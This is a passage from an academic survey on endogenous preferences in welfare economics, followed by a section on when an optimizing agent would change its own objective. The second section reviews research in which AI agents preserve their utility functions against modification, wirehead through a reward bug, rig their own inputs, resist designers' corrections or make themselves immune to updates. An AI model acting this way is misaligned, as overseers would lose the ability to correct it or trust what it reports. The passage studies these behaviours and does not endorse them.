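An economist first has to decide which choices to respect. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, would ignore a choice that rests on a misunderstanding, as when a woman picks a box of pears because she thinks it contains bananas. He would still respect her taste for bananas, because he sees no objective basis for correcting what people want for its own sake. If the remaining choices conflict, he accepts the ambiguity. For example, if someone would sell an object for \$3 in one setting but only for \$5 in another, he concludes that they gain between \$3 and \$5 from owning it.

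Suppose that in case A coastal people would need 4,000 a year to accept life in the mountains, and mountain people would need 3,000 to accept life on the coast. Nobody is mistaken about either place. Moving the families to the mountains is therefore worth between −4,000 and +3,000 a year to each of them, depending on which tastes are used to judge it, and the relation does not rank the move as better or worse. It does rank the move as better if it comes with 5,000 a year, since people with either set of tastes would accept that. In the example with three towns, the relation avoids the cycle because people with city tastes choose the coast over the mountains, but it leaves all three towns unranked.

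So the criterion is weakest where a policy changes tastes the most. An economist can strengthen it by excluding some choices, as proponents of taxes for present-biased smokers do when they disregard what smokers choose on the day. But in the two towns, excluding either set of choices would prejudge the question.

Robert Sugden goes further and stops ranking satisfactions at all. In his work from 2004 onwards, he proposes to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. In its simplest form, the criterion compares sets of options:

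$$O' \text{ is better than } O \quad\text{if}\quad O \subset O'.$$

A government that lets families live in either town does better than one that makes them live on the coast, whatever their tastes are now or will become. Sugden imagines a person who accepts responsibility for all her choices, past and future, even if they don't fit together. He sees no need to find out what she would want if her preferences were consistent.

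This has a drawback in case B. If moving house costs 2,000 and families are free to move every year, they may go back and forth until they run out of money, yet their freedom still counts as a benefit under the criterion. Losing any option also counts as a harm, although some people would pay to have cigarettes removed from the house. If the government can only afford to build in one town, the two sets of options don't overlap and the criterion can't rank them. A campaign that changes what people want without changing what they can have doesn't affect the assessment.

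### What remains of consumer sovereignty

Economists often defend markets by appealing to consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' wants should determine what firms produce. This principle combines the claim that consumers, not officials, should decide what consumers buy with the claim that an economy works well if firms supply what consumers want.

The second claim is doubtful if firms can influence those wants. Suppose a drink costs 2 to make and customers value it at 3. The firm can spend another 1 per bottle either on a better recipe, which makes the drink worth 5 by customers' present tastes, or on advertisements, which lead them to value the old drink at 6. If it can charge the most customers will pay, it earns 2 from the better recipe and 3 from the advertisements, so it advertises. Customers then pay 6 for a drink that is worth 6 by their new tastes but only 3 by their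 old ones. The firm's profit therefore doesn't show whether it served an existing want or created a new one.

Stigler and Becker could answer that the advertisements made it cheaper for customers to produce prestige, but an economist would need separate evidence for that. The same problem arises for whole institutions. Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values, tastes and personalities as well as distributing goods. A society that relies on markets and one that relies on shared provision may each suit the people who grew up in it, as in case A. We can't choose between the two societies by pointing out that each gives its members what they want.

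Consumer sovereignty is easier to defend for small decisions. If a town is deciding whether to allow a second bakery, nobody's tastes will change much, and what people would pay for bread is reasonable evidence of how much they would benefit. Even when tastes do change, one can still believe that people should run their own lives without believing that their purchases measure their welfare.

Von Weizsäcker even regards the power to change tastes as an advantage of markets. If people are biased towards what they have, a majority will vote against many projects they would approve of after living with them. In a market, an entrepreneur can go ahead without a vote, and customers can learn to like the result. But governments can do this as well. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing the city centre to cars. People protested, but the change proved very popular once it was in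 place.

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) uses Ljubljana to show that later approval may prove little. Residents may have learned that they were wrong about the effects, for example if they had expected shops to close, in which case we should trust their later view. Or they may prefer whatever arrangement exists, and would have approved of the traffic too.

### Recent responses

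Some economists look for preferences that are stable enough to serve as a standard. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2025) defend nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, by appeal to preferences that are sufficiently stable, reasonable, autonomous and connected with a person's well-being. Suppose someone wants to walk more but always takes the lift. Painting the stairs to look like piano keys may get him to use them, and this is an improvement because he wants to walk more.

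The 2026 article accepts that this can work for stairs and cafeterias, but doubts that it works for large policies. A city without cars may change how much people enjoy being outdoors, or how they feel about a slower commute. If a policy changes people's deeper values along with their everyday preferences, those values can't provide a fixed standard either. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), who consider the design of a new urban district, conclude that when preferences are endogenous, a substantive account of what makes life go well may be a better guide. They also leave open the option of relying on more fundamental preferences.

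The article's own proposal combines Bernheim and Rangel's ranges with other evidence. Suppose an efficient appliance has an equal chance of saving its owner €1,500 or losing her €1,000. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, the appliance is worth −€250 to her. If a law makes such appliances the norm and she comes to weigh losses and gains equally, it is worth +€250. The article treats her preference as inherently imprecise, covering the whole range between these values. Officials would then use other evidence, such as a randomized trial of people's well-being, to choose a value within the range. If the trial suggested a benefit of €600, they could not use that figure, because she would not value the appliance that highly in any relevant circumstances.

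These limits protect people less than they appear to, because the range includes tastes that the policy itself would create. The better a government is at changing people's tastes, the wider the range becomes and the more the government can justify. Under the article's proposal, officials can exclude tastes formed in suspect circumstances, but this exclusion is meant mainly for tastes based on false beliefs, and people can come to like something without believing anything false.

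The extra evidence may have the same problem. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives. If the mountain families rate their happiness 8 out of 10 and the coastal families rate theirs 7, the mountain families may be happier, or they may have learned to expect less.

In *What to Do about Preference Change?*, Hargreaves Heap (2024) calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics. He looks to philosophy and politics for an answer, and links that answer to constitutional welfare economics, which generally evaluates the rules people live under instead of the outcomes they end up with. The families could ask whether the decision about the two towns was open to challenge, and whether anyone could leave afterwards. They could agree on such rules without agreeing on where it is better to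 live. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they will judge the rules by values they acquired under earlier rules.

A government or seller might also change someone's tastes on purpose. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, defines a manipulation externality for economies in which advanced AI systems can model how people form their preferences. Another agent imposes this externality on a person if its action alters the process that turns her history into her preferences, and this changes which affordable options she prefers to the one she has. The change must also be one that nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated her for or brought under a system of rights. Unlike pollution, a manipulation externality alters the preferences that economists would use to measure its harm.

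Perrier counts a change in preferences as benign rather than manipulative if it comes from public information or the person's own learning, or if there is still nothing she can afford that she would rather have. The drink advertisements could count as manipulation if they made customers switch from something they had been content with. But because the definition considers only options that people can afford, a campaign that taught poor people to stop wanting what they can't afford would count as benign. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the sour grapes to argue that such contentment is poor evidence of welfare.

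## When an optimizer would change its own objectives

An economist judging a change of taste from outside can choose among several standards, but an agent considering a change to its own objective has only its present objective when it decides. If it judges the change by that objective, it usually has nothing to gain.

### Why changing does not normally pay

Let A be the set of acts open to an agent tomorrow, and let $a_u$ be the act that its utility function u rates highest. If the agent keeps u, it will choose $a_u$. It can instead hand the choice to a future self that maximizes another function, v, and will choose $a_v$. Both acts belong to A, so

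$$u(a_u)=\max_{a\in A}u(a)\;\ge\;u(a_v).$$

Judged by u, switching to v can't make the agent better off. It makes no difference if v leads to an act that u rates just as highly, as when v doubles every number in u. Otherwise it leaves the agent worse off. New information doesn't change this, because an agent that keeps u will choose the best act by u whatever it learns. With many periods, the argument applies to the last choice first and then to each earlier one.

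In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes the same argument about artificial intelligence and concludes that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he imagines a system that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against everything it used to want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a robot that values only chess resists even a harmless-looking attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

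The derivation makes five assumptions:

- The present function u judges the change.
- Outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and not on which objective it has.
- The later self finds the best act without error or effort.
- A later self that keeps u will still want to carry out today's plan.
- The agent knows what u is.

If any of these fails, a change can pay.

### Judging by an objective one does not yet have

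Suppose the agent gives u a weight of λ and gives the rest to the function it would adopt. Changing then pays if

$$\lambda\,u(a_v)+(1-\lambda)\,v(a_v)>u(a_u).$$

This is the condition in Bernheim and colleagues' chosen-preferences model, where the club-goer converts to opera if λ is below 4/9. The condition is easier to meet when the new function assigns large values. If $u(a_u)$ is 6, $u(a_v)$ is 1 and λ is 0.9, it is met whenever $v(a_v)$ exceeds 51. An agent that could adopt any function would therefore convert at any λ below 1, and it would choose a function that gives its life the highest value the scale allows. The model avoids this by limiting people's choice to a few worldviews.

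The old objective does not endorse such a change. By u alone, the agent in the example loses 5.

### Objectives that other people respond to

Let r(v) be the way others treat an agent when they know that its objective is v. Changing pays, by u itself, if

$$u\big(a_v,r(v)\big)>u\big(a_u,r(u)\big).$$

In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner who wants profit earns more with a manager who also wants sales. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, accepts a similar exception to his view that artificial systems will protect their utility functions. A system might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack.

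In the 2013 article, Omohundro adds cases in which the other party demands the change. Rather than be destroyed, a system that has lost a war may accept a modified utility function that keeps some of its original goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

An agent that changes its objective in exchange for help can gain from each bargain, judged by its objective at the time, and still end up with nothing it originally wanted. Suppose an agent cares only about poetry and can print 100 volumes on its own. An ally that cares only about maps offers to help if the agent agrees to value volumes of poetry and maps equally. Together they will print 120 volumes of each, so the agent gains 20 by its original objective. Later it unexpectedly meets a third party, which offers to help print 300 volumes of maps if the agent stops caring about poetry. By the agent's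 current objective, the existing arrangement is worth 240 and the offer is worth 300, so it accepts, and nobody prints poetry any more.

The agent could have protected itself by making the first change rule out any later change that scored worse under its original function. The ally would then have had less reason to trust it, because the agent's original love of poetry would still limit how it could change.

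*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a formal test for an incentive to change one's own goal. The test caps the value of each situation the agent could reach with a changed goal at what the same situation would be worth with the goal preserved, judging both by the present goal. If the cap changes which acts are best, the goal encourages what the paper calls goal tampering. By this test, the tenant who only wants money has such an incentive. She loses 200 without a known temper, so capping the value of having one at −200 removes her reason to acquire it.

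### Objectives that matter in themselves

An agent may also care about which objective it has. Let g(v) be the value that u places on having v, after subtracting the cost of acquiring or keeping it. Changing pays if

$$u(a_v)+g(v)>u(a_u)+g(u).$$

A woman whose present tastes rate a year at the club at 6 and a year at the opera at 4 should learn to prefer opera if being an opera lover is itself worth more than 2 to her. Such a person has a preference over preferences. Becker and Mulligan's consumer has one too if her objective assigns value to the discount factor she buys.

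Omohundro's remaining exceptions are of this kind. If a system's goal is for the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should overwrite that function. He considers this case obscure and thinks nobody is likely to build such a system. Or a utility function might take up so much storage that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to use. If deleting a part brings a benefit s and has a probability p of later causing a loss L, deletion is worthwhile when s is greater than pL.

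The old objective endorses all of these changes. But the condition rules nothing out unless there is evidence, other than the change itself, of how much the agent values the new taste.

### Later selves who disagree or make mistakes

If an agent discounts like Strotz's planner, leaving its utility function alone does not preserve today's ranking. The agent at date τ should therefore compare v with what its unaltered successor would do. Changing pays if

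$$u_\tau(a_v)>u_\tau(a_{u_{\tau+1}}).$$

On Monday, the opera-goer who plans to study a score gives Wednesday 90% of Tuesday's weight (0.45/0.5). On Tuesday, she will give it only 50% and drop the plan. If she could make her Tuesday self keep the 90% weight, that self would study, and she would gain 1.1 by Monday's standards. Any weight above 62.5% (5/8, the cost of studying divided by its benefit) would have the same effect.

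She changes her later discounting to preserve her current ranking. She doesn't have to become more patient on Monday to do this, and her unaltered Tuesday self would object to the change.

Temptation gives a person a different reason to change her preferences. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a woman who would pay to have cigarettes removed from the house should pay as much for a treatment that removed her temptation to smoke, even though her behavior would stay the same.

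Mistakes and mental effort can justify a change even when plans are consistent. Let $\hat a_v$ be the act that a self with objective v would really choose, and C(v) the cost of working it out. Changing pays if

$$u(\hat a_v)-C(v)>u(\hat a_u)-C(u).$$

A simple rule can be better than constant calculation. Stigler and Becker's shopper, for example, searches for the cheapest seller only once in twenty purchases. Simply preferring her usual shop would save her as much effort as the rule, provided the preference faded in time for the next search.

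A new taste can also offset a known error. In the handwashing example, a woman with a projection bias of 0.5 sees only half of the future benefit of 1.125, which is too little to justify an effort of 1. If she acquired a dislike of dirty hands that made each wash worth another 0.5 to her, she would start washing them and gain 0.125 by her original utility function. But to choose this taste, she has to recognize her error now and still expect to make it later. If the same error distorts her choice of taste, the new taste may make things worse.

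### Not knowing what one wants

Suppose a woman thinks that either of two functions might describe what she really values, and gives each a 50% chance.

| Function | Folk club | Opera |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 10 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If she acts on the average, she goes to the opera and expects 5.5. If she first finds out which function is right and then maximizes it, she expects (6 + 10)/2 = 8. Finding out is worth up to 2.5 to her. This is an instance of a general inequality:

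$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_a u_i(a)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(a)\big].$$

Delaney and colleagues' consumers are in this position when they decide whether to try an unfamiliar good. An observer would see the woman's objective change from the average of the two functions to one of them, but all along she wanted whatever is actually valuable to her.

Now suppose that the average is her actual taste rather than an estimate, and that some process is about to replace it with one of the two functions, each with a probability of 50%. She would then go to the club half the time and to the opera half the time, which her present taste values at 5 on average. She should resist the change, because she can get 5.5 by going to the opera every time. The numbers and the later behaviour are the same in both cases, so an agent's attitude to learning depends on whether its objective includes the uncertainty.

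### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument for goal preservation into theorems. At each step t, their agent chooses an act in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have at the next step, then observes the result. Let $h_k$ be the history of acts and observations up to step k. Each utility function gives every history a value between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that picks an act after any history, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent will follow at step k if it has modified itself.

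Everitt and colleagues define three agents by what they maximize:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\beta^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\beta^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\dots}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\beta^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but the ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. Only the realistic agent takes into account how modifying itself would change its later actions.

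In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 forever. Suppose β is 0.9, good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and after using the bug the agent stops caring about chess and wins nothing.

| Agent | Value it assigns to keeping its utility function | Value it assigns to setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
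| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by always choosing the utility function that equals 1, because this yields 1/(1 − β), the highest value possible. The result also holds if the agent foresees how its behaviour will change. Such an agent resembles a chooser in Bernheim and colleagues' model with λ = 0 and no limit on the worldviews available. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards.

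The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. It correctly judges outcomes by its current objectives, but it doesn't foresee how a modification will change its later behavior. Pollak's consumers similarly form habits without noticing.

For the realistic agent, let $Q_1(h,a)$ be the value by the original function $u_1$ of doing a after history h. If the original policy is optimal, then at every history the agent actually reaches,

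$$Q_1\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

At every step t, the agent acts as well by its original objective as its original self would have, however it has changed itself by then. If it adopted a policy that would choose a worse act after some possible observation, it would lower expected utility, because the model gives every observation a positive probability. Adopting that policy therefore could not have been optimal. This is the baseline inequality applied one step at a time. A later policy may still act badly in situations that the agent never reaches.

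Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result, that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its discounting. However, the proof lets the agent modify itself only when this brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to choose freely between equally good options and show that it still makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

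The theorem assumes that neither utility nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on self-modifications, so it does not cover cases where observers respond to an agent's objective or the agent values having a particular one. It also does not rule out an agent keeping its utility function but tampering with its observations. For example, a realistic chess player could rig the chess program to report victories. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give agents a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own inputs. They compare agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and find that the box undermines the utility functions of all except the knowledge-seeking agent. In a companion 2011 paper on self-modification, Orseau and Ring used value functions that Everitt and colleagues describe as equivalent to their own realistic value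 function.

A realistic agent is safe as judged by $u_1$, which may be the wrong standard. If its designers specified $u_1$ badly, it will resist their corrections. If they intended it to learn better values by replacing $u_1$ over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, like the woman who wanted to keep her average taste. Everitt and colleagues add that it might stop exploring its surroundings, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

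Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents by definition maximize the measure used to judge their performance. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, not to goals it has abandoned. In Everitt and colleagues' model, though, the agent chooses its next utility function as part of its current act, and it evaluates the consequences with its current function. A realistic agent that chose a worse successor function would make its mistake while it still had the old goal. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the theorem, but the theorem can't show that every rational agent must be realistic in this sense.

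### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when a realistic agent is slightly imperfect. Their ε-optimizer always chooses an act whose expected value is within ε of the best. If it can modify itself, its average loss from step t onwards, compared with its original policy, can be as large as

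$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right).$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only $\beta^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates a mistake worth ε today may adopt a successor that will do very badly much later. With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the loss from step 21 onwards could be 0.8, and from step 45 onwards it could be the full 10, the highest possible value. An agent that had the same flaw but couldn't modify itself would lose at most 0.1 from any step onwards.

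Other flaws do not grow in this way. A perfect optimizer whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If its beliefs are wrong by up to 0.01, the bound is about 1.65. Self-modification does not raise either bound, because the agent never adopts a policy that looks worse according to its almost correct knowledge. The same is true if it discounts at the wrong rate. Setting ε to 0 in the result for imperfect optimizers gives Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

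These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate so quickly. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. For someone who discounts the future as the agent does, the total loss is small, worth at most ε today. But it is serious for someone who cares about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

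Limited evidence causes a related problem. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that an agent that selects changes to itself by their measured utility can overfit, picking changes that suit its particular test cases. Suppose an agent tries 100 modifications on 10 tasks each, and every modification has a true success rate of 50%. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will score 9 or better, and the agent will adopt it even though it is no better than the others.

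*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a tension between utility and learning, in which changes that improve performance now can destroy the conditions for learning later. For example, an agent may make itself resistant to future updates, so that later feedback has no effect.

No general method can thoroughly check every successor. Suppose a program could always tell whether a proposed successor will act as u recommends. Someone could then write a successor that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives an impossibility result from adversarial successors built with Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can refer to their own descriptions. Like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an agent can rewrite itself only when it has proved that the change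 is better by its present utility function, but it will then miss any improvement it cannot prove.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent whose language model stays fixed while the prompts, tools and code around it evolve. Every version is judged on the same distribution of users' tasks, which is set outside the agent, so no version can gain by changing what counts as success. The measured reward reflects what users want only under a further condition.

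### Would an agent merge its conflicting aims?

So far the agent has had one utility function at a time. People often have several conflicting aims, and Omohundro expects artificial systems to have them too. For example, a robot might have to weigh playing chess against playing checkers. He argues that such a system will move towards a single utility function, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and other agents could take money from her at every stop.

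Suppose a woman has 100 free hours and wants to write a novel and learn the cello. For either aim, x hours of work are worth √x. She alternates between the two and loses 30 hours to clearing her desk, retuning the cello and remembering where she was. That leaves 35 hours for each aim, worth about 5.9 each.

She could instead maximize one function with weight w on writing:

$$w\sqrt{x}+(1-w)\sqrt{100-x},\qquad x=\frac{100\,w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

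At w = 0.5 each aim gets 50 hours, worth 7.1, so the merger serves both aims better than the conflict did. The same is true for any w between about 0.42 and 0.58, though a higher w favors writing and a lower one favors the cello. At w = 0.7 writing gets 84 hours and the cello only 16, which leaves the cello worse off than under the conflict.

If she lost no time switching between aims, each would already get 50 hours. Any merger that changed this split would serve one of them less well. Merging therefore serves every aim better only if the conflict was wasting something.

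Alternatively, one aim may already determine the decision about her future objectives. If that aim is writing, she would set w to 1 and write for all 100 hours. A compromise would give up writing time for nothing in return, unless the other aim could interfere later. This takeover is the baseline case again, with the wish to write in the role of u.

Even when her aims conflict wastefully, she can stop the waste without merging them. A timetable that gave half the year to each aim would save nearly all the lost hours. She could also refuse any trade unless it was acceptable under both aims, and nobody could then lead her through a circle of trades that left her worse off. Omohundro's argument shows why an agent should avoid such losses, but an agent can avoid them without completing its preferences. An observer might describe the woman with the timetable as maximizing a weighted sum, because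 her hours fit w = 0.5, although she has never decided how the two aims compare.

The calculation also assumes that each aim has a meaningful numerical scale, that she knows which divisions of time are possible, and that the agreement will last. The last assumption is doubtful if the aims discount the future at different rates. Suppose each year of delay multiplies the value of writing by 0.9 and the value of playing the cello by 0.5, and the two aims begin with equal weights. The plan that maximizes their combined discounted value gives writing 50% of her time this year, 76% next year and 97% two years after that. If she reset the weights to equal each year, she would abandon this plan, as Strotz's planner would. If she kept to it, she would have almost given up the cello by the fourth year, and her wish to play would then give her a reason to reopen the agreement.

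The table sets out when each change would satisfy the objective that the agent started with.

| Assumption relaxed | Direction of change | Does the old objective endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The present objective judges | Towards objectives that rate the agent's future life highly | No, unless the new acts are equally good by the old objective |
| Outcomes depend on acts alone, but others respond to objectives | Towards credible threats, promises and concessions | Yes, if others can see the change and it lasts, though later changes may not serve the original objective |
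| Outcomes depend on acts alone, but the agent values or pays for its objective | Towards objectives that are pleasant, admirable or cheap to keep | Yes, if this outweighs the loss from worse acts |
| The later self optimizes without error or effort | Towards simple rules and tastes that offset known errors | Yes, if the agent understands its errors; otherwise the change may go in any direction |
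| Plans are time-consistent | Towards today's ranking of future dates | Yes by today's ranking, but not by the unaltered later one |
| The agent knows its objective | Towards the objective it discovers to be right | Yes, if the old objective includes the uncertainty; otherwise it resists |
| The agent has a single objective | Towards a weighted sum of its aims, or control by one of them | Every aim does only if conflict was wasteful and the weights suit them all; a ruling aim endorses its own takeover |
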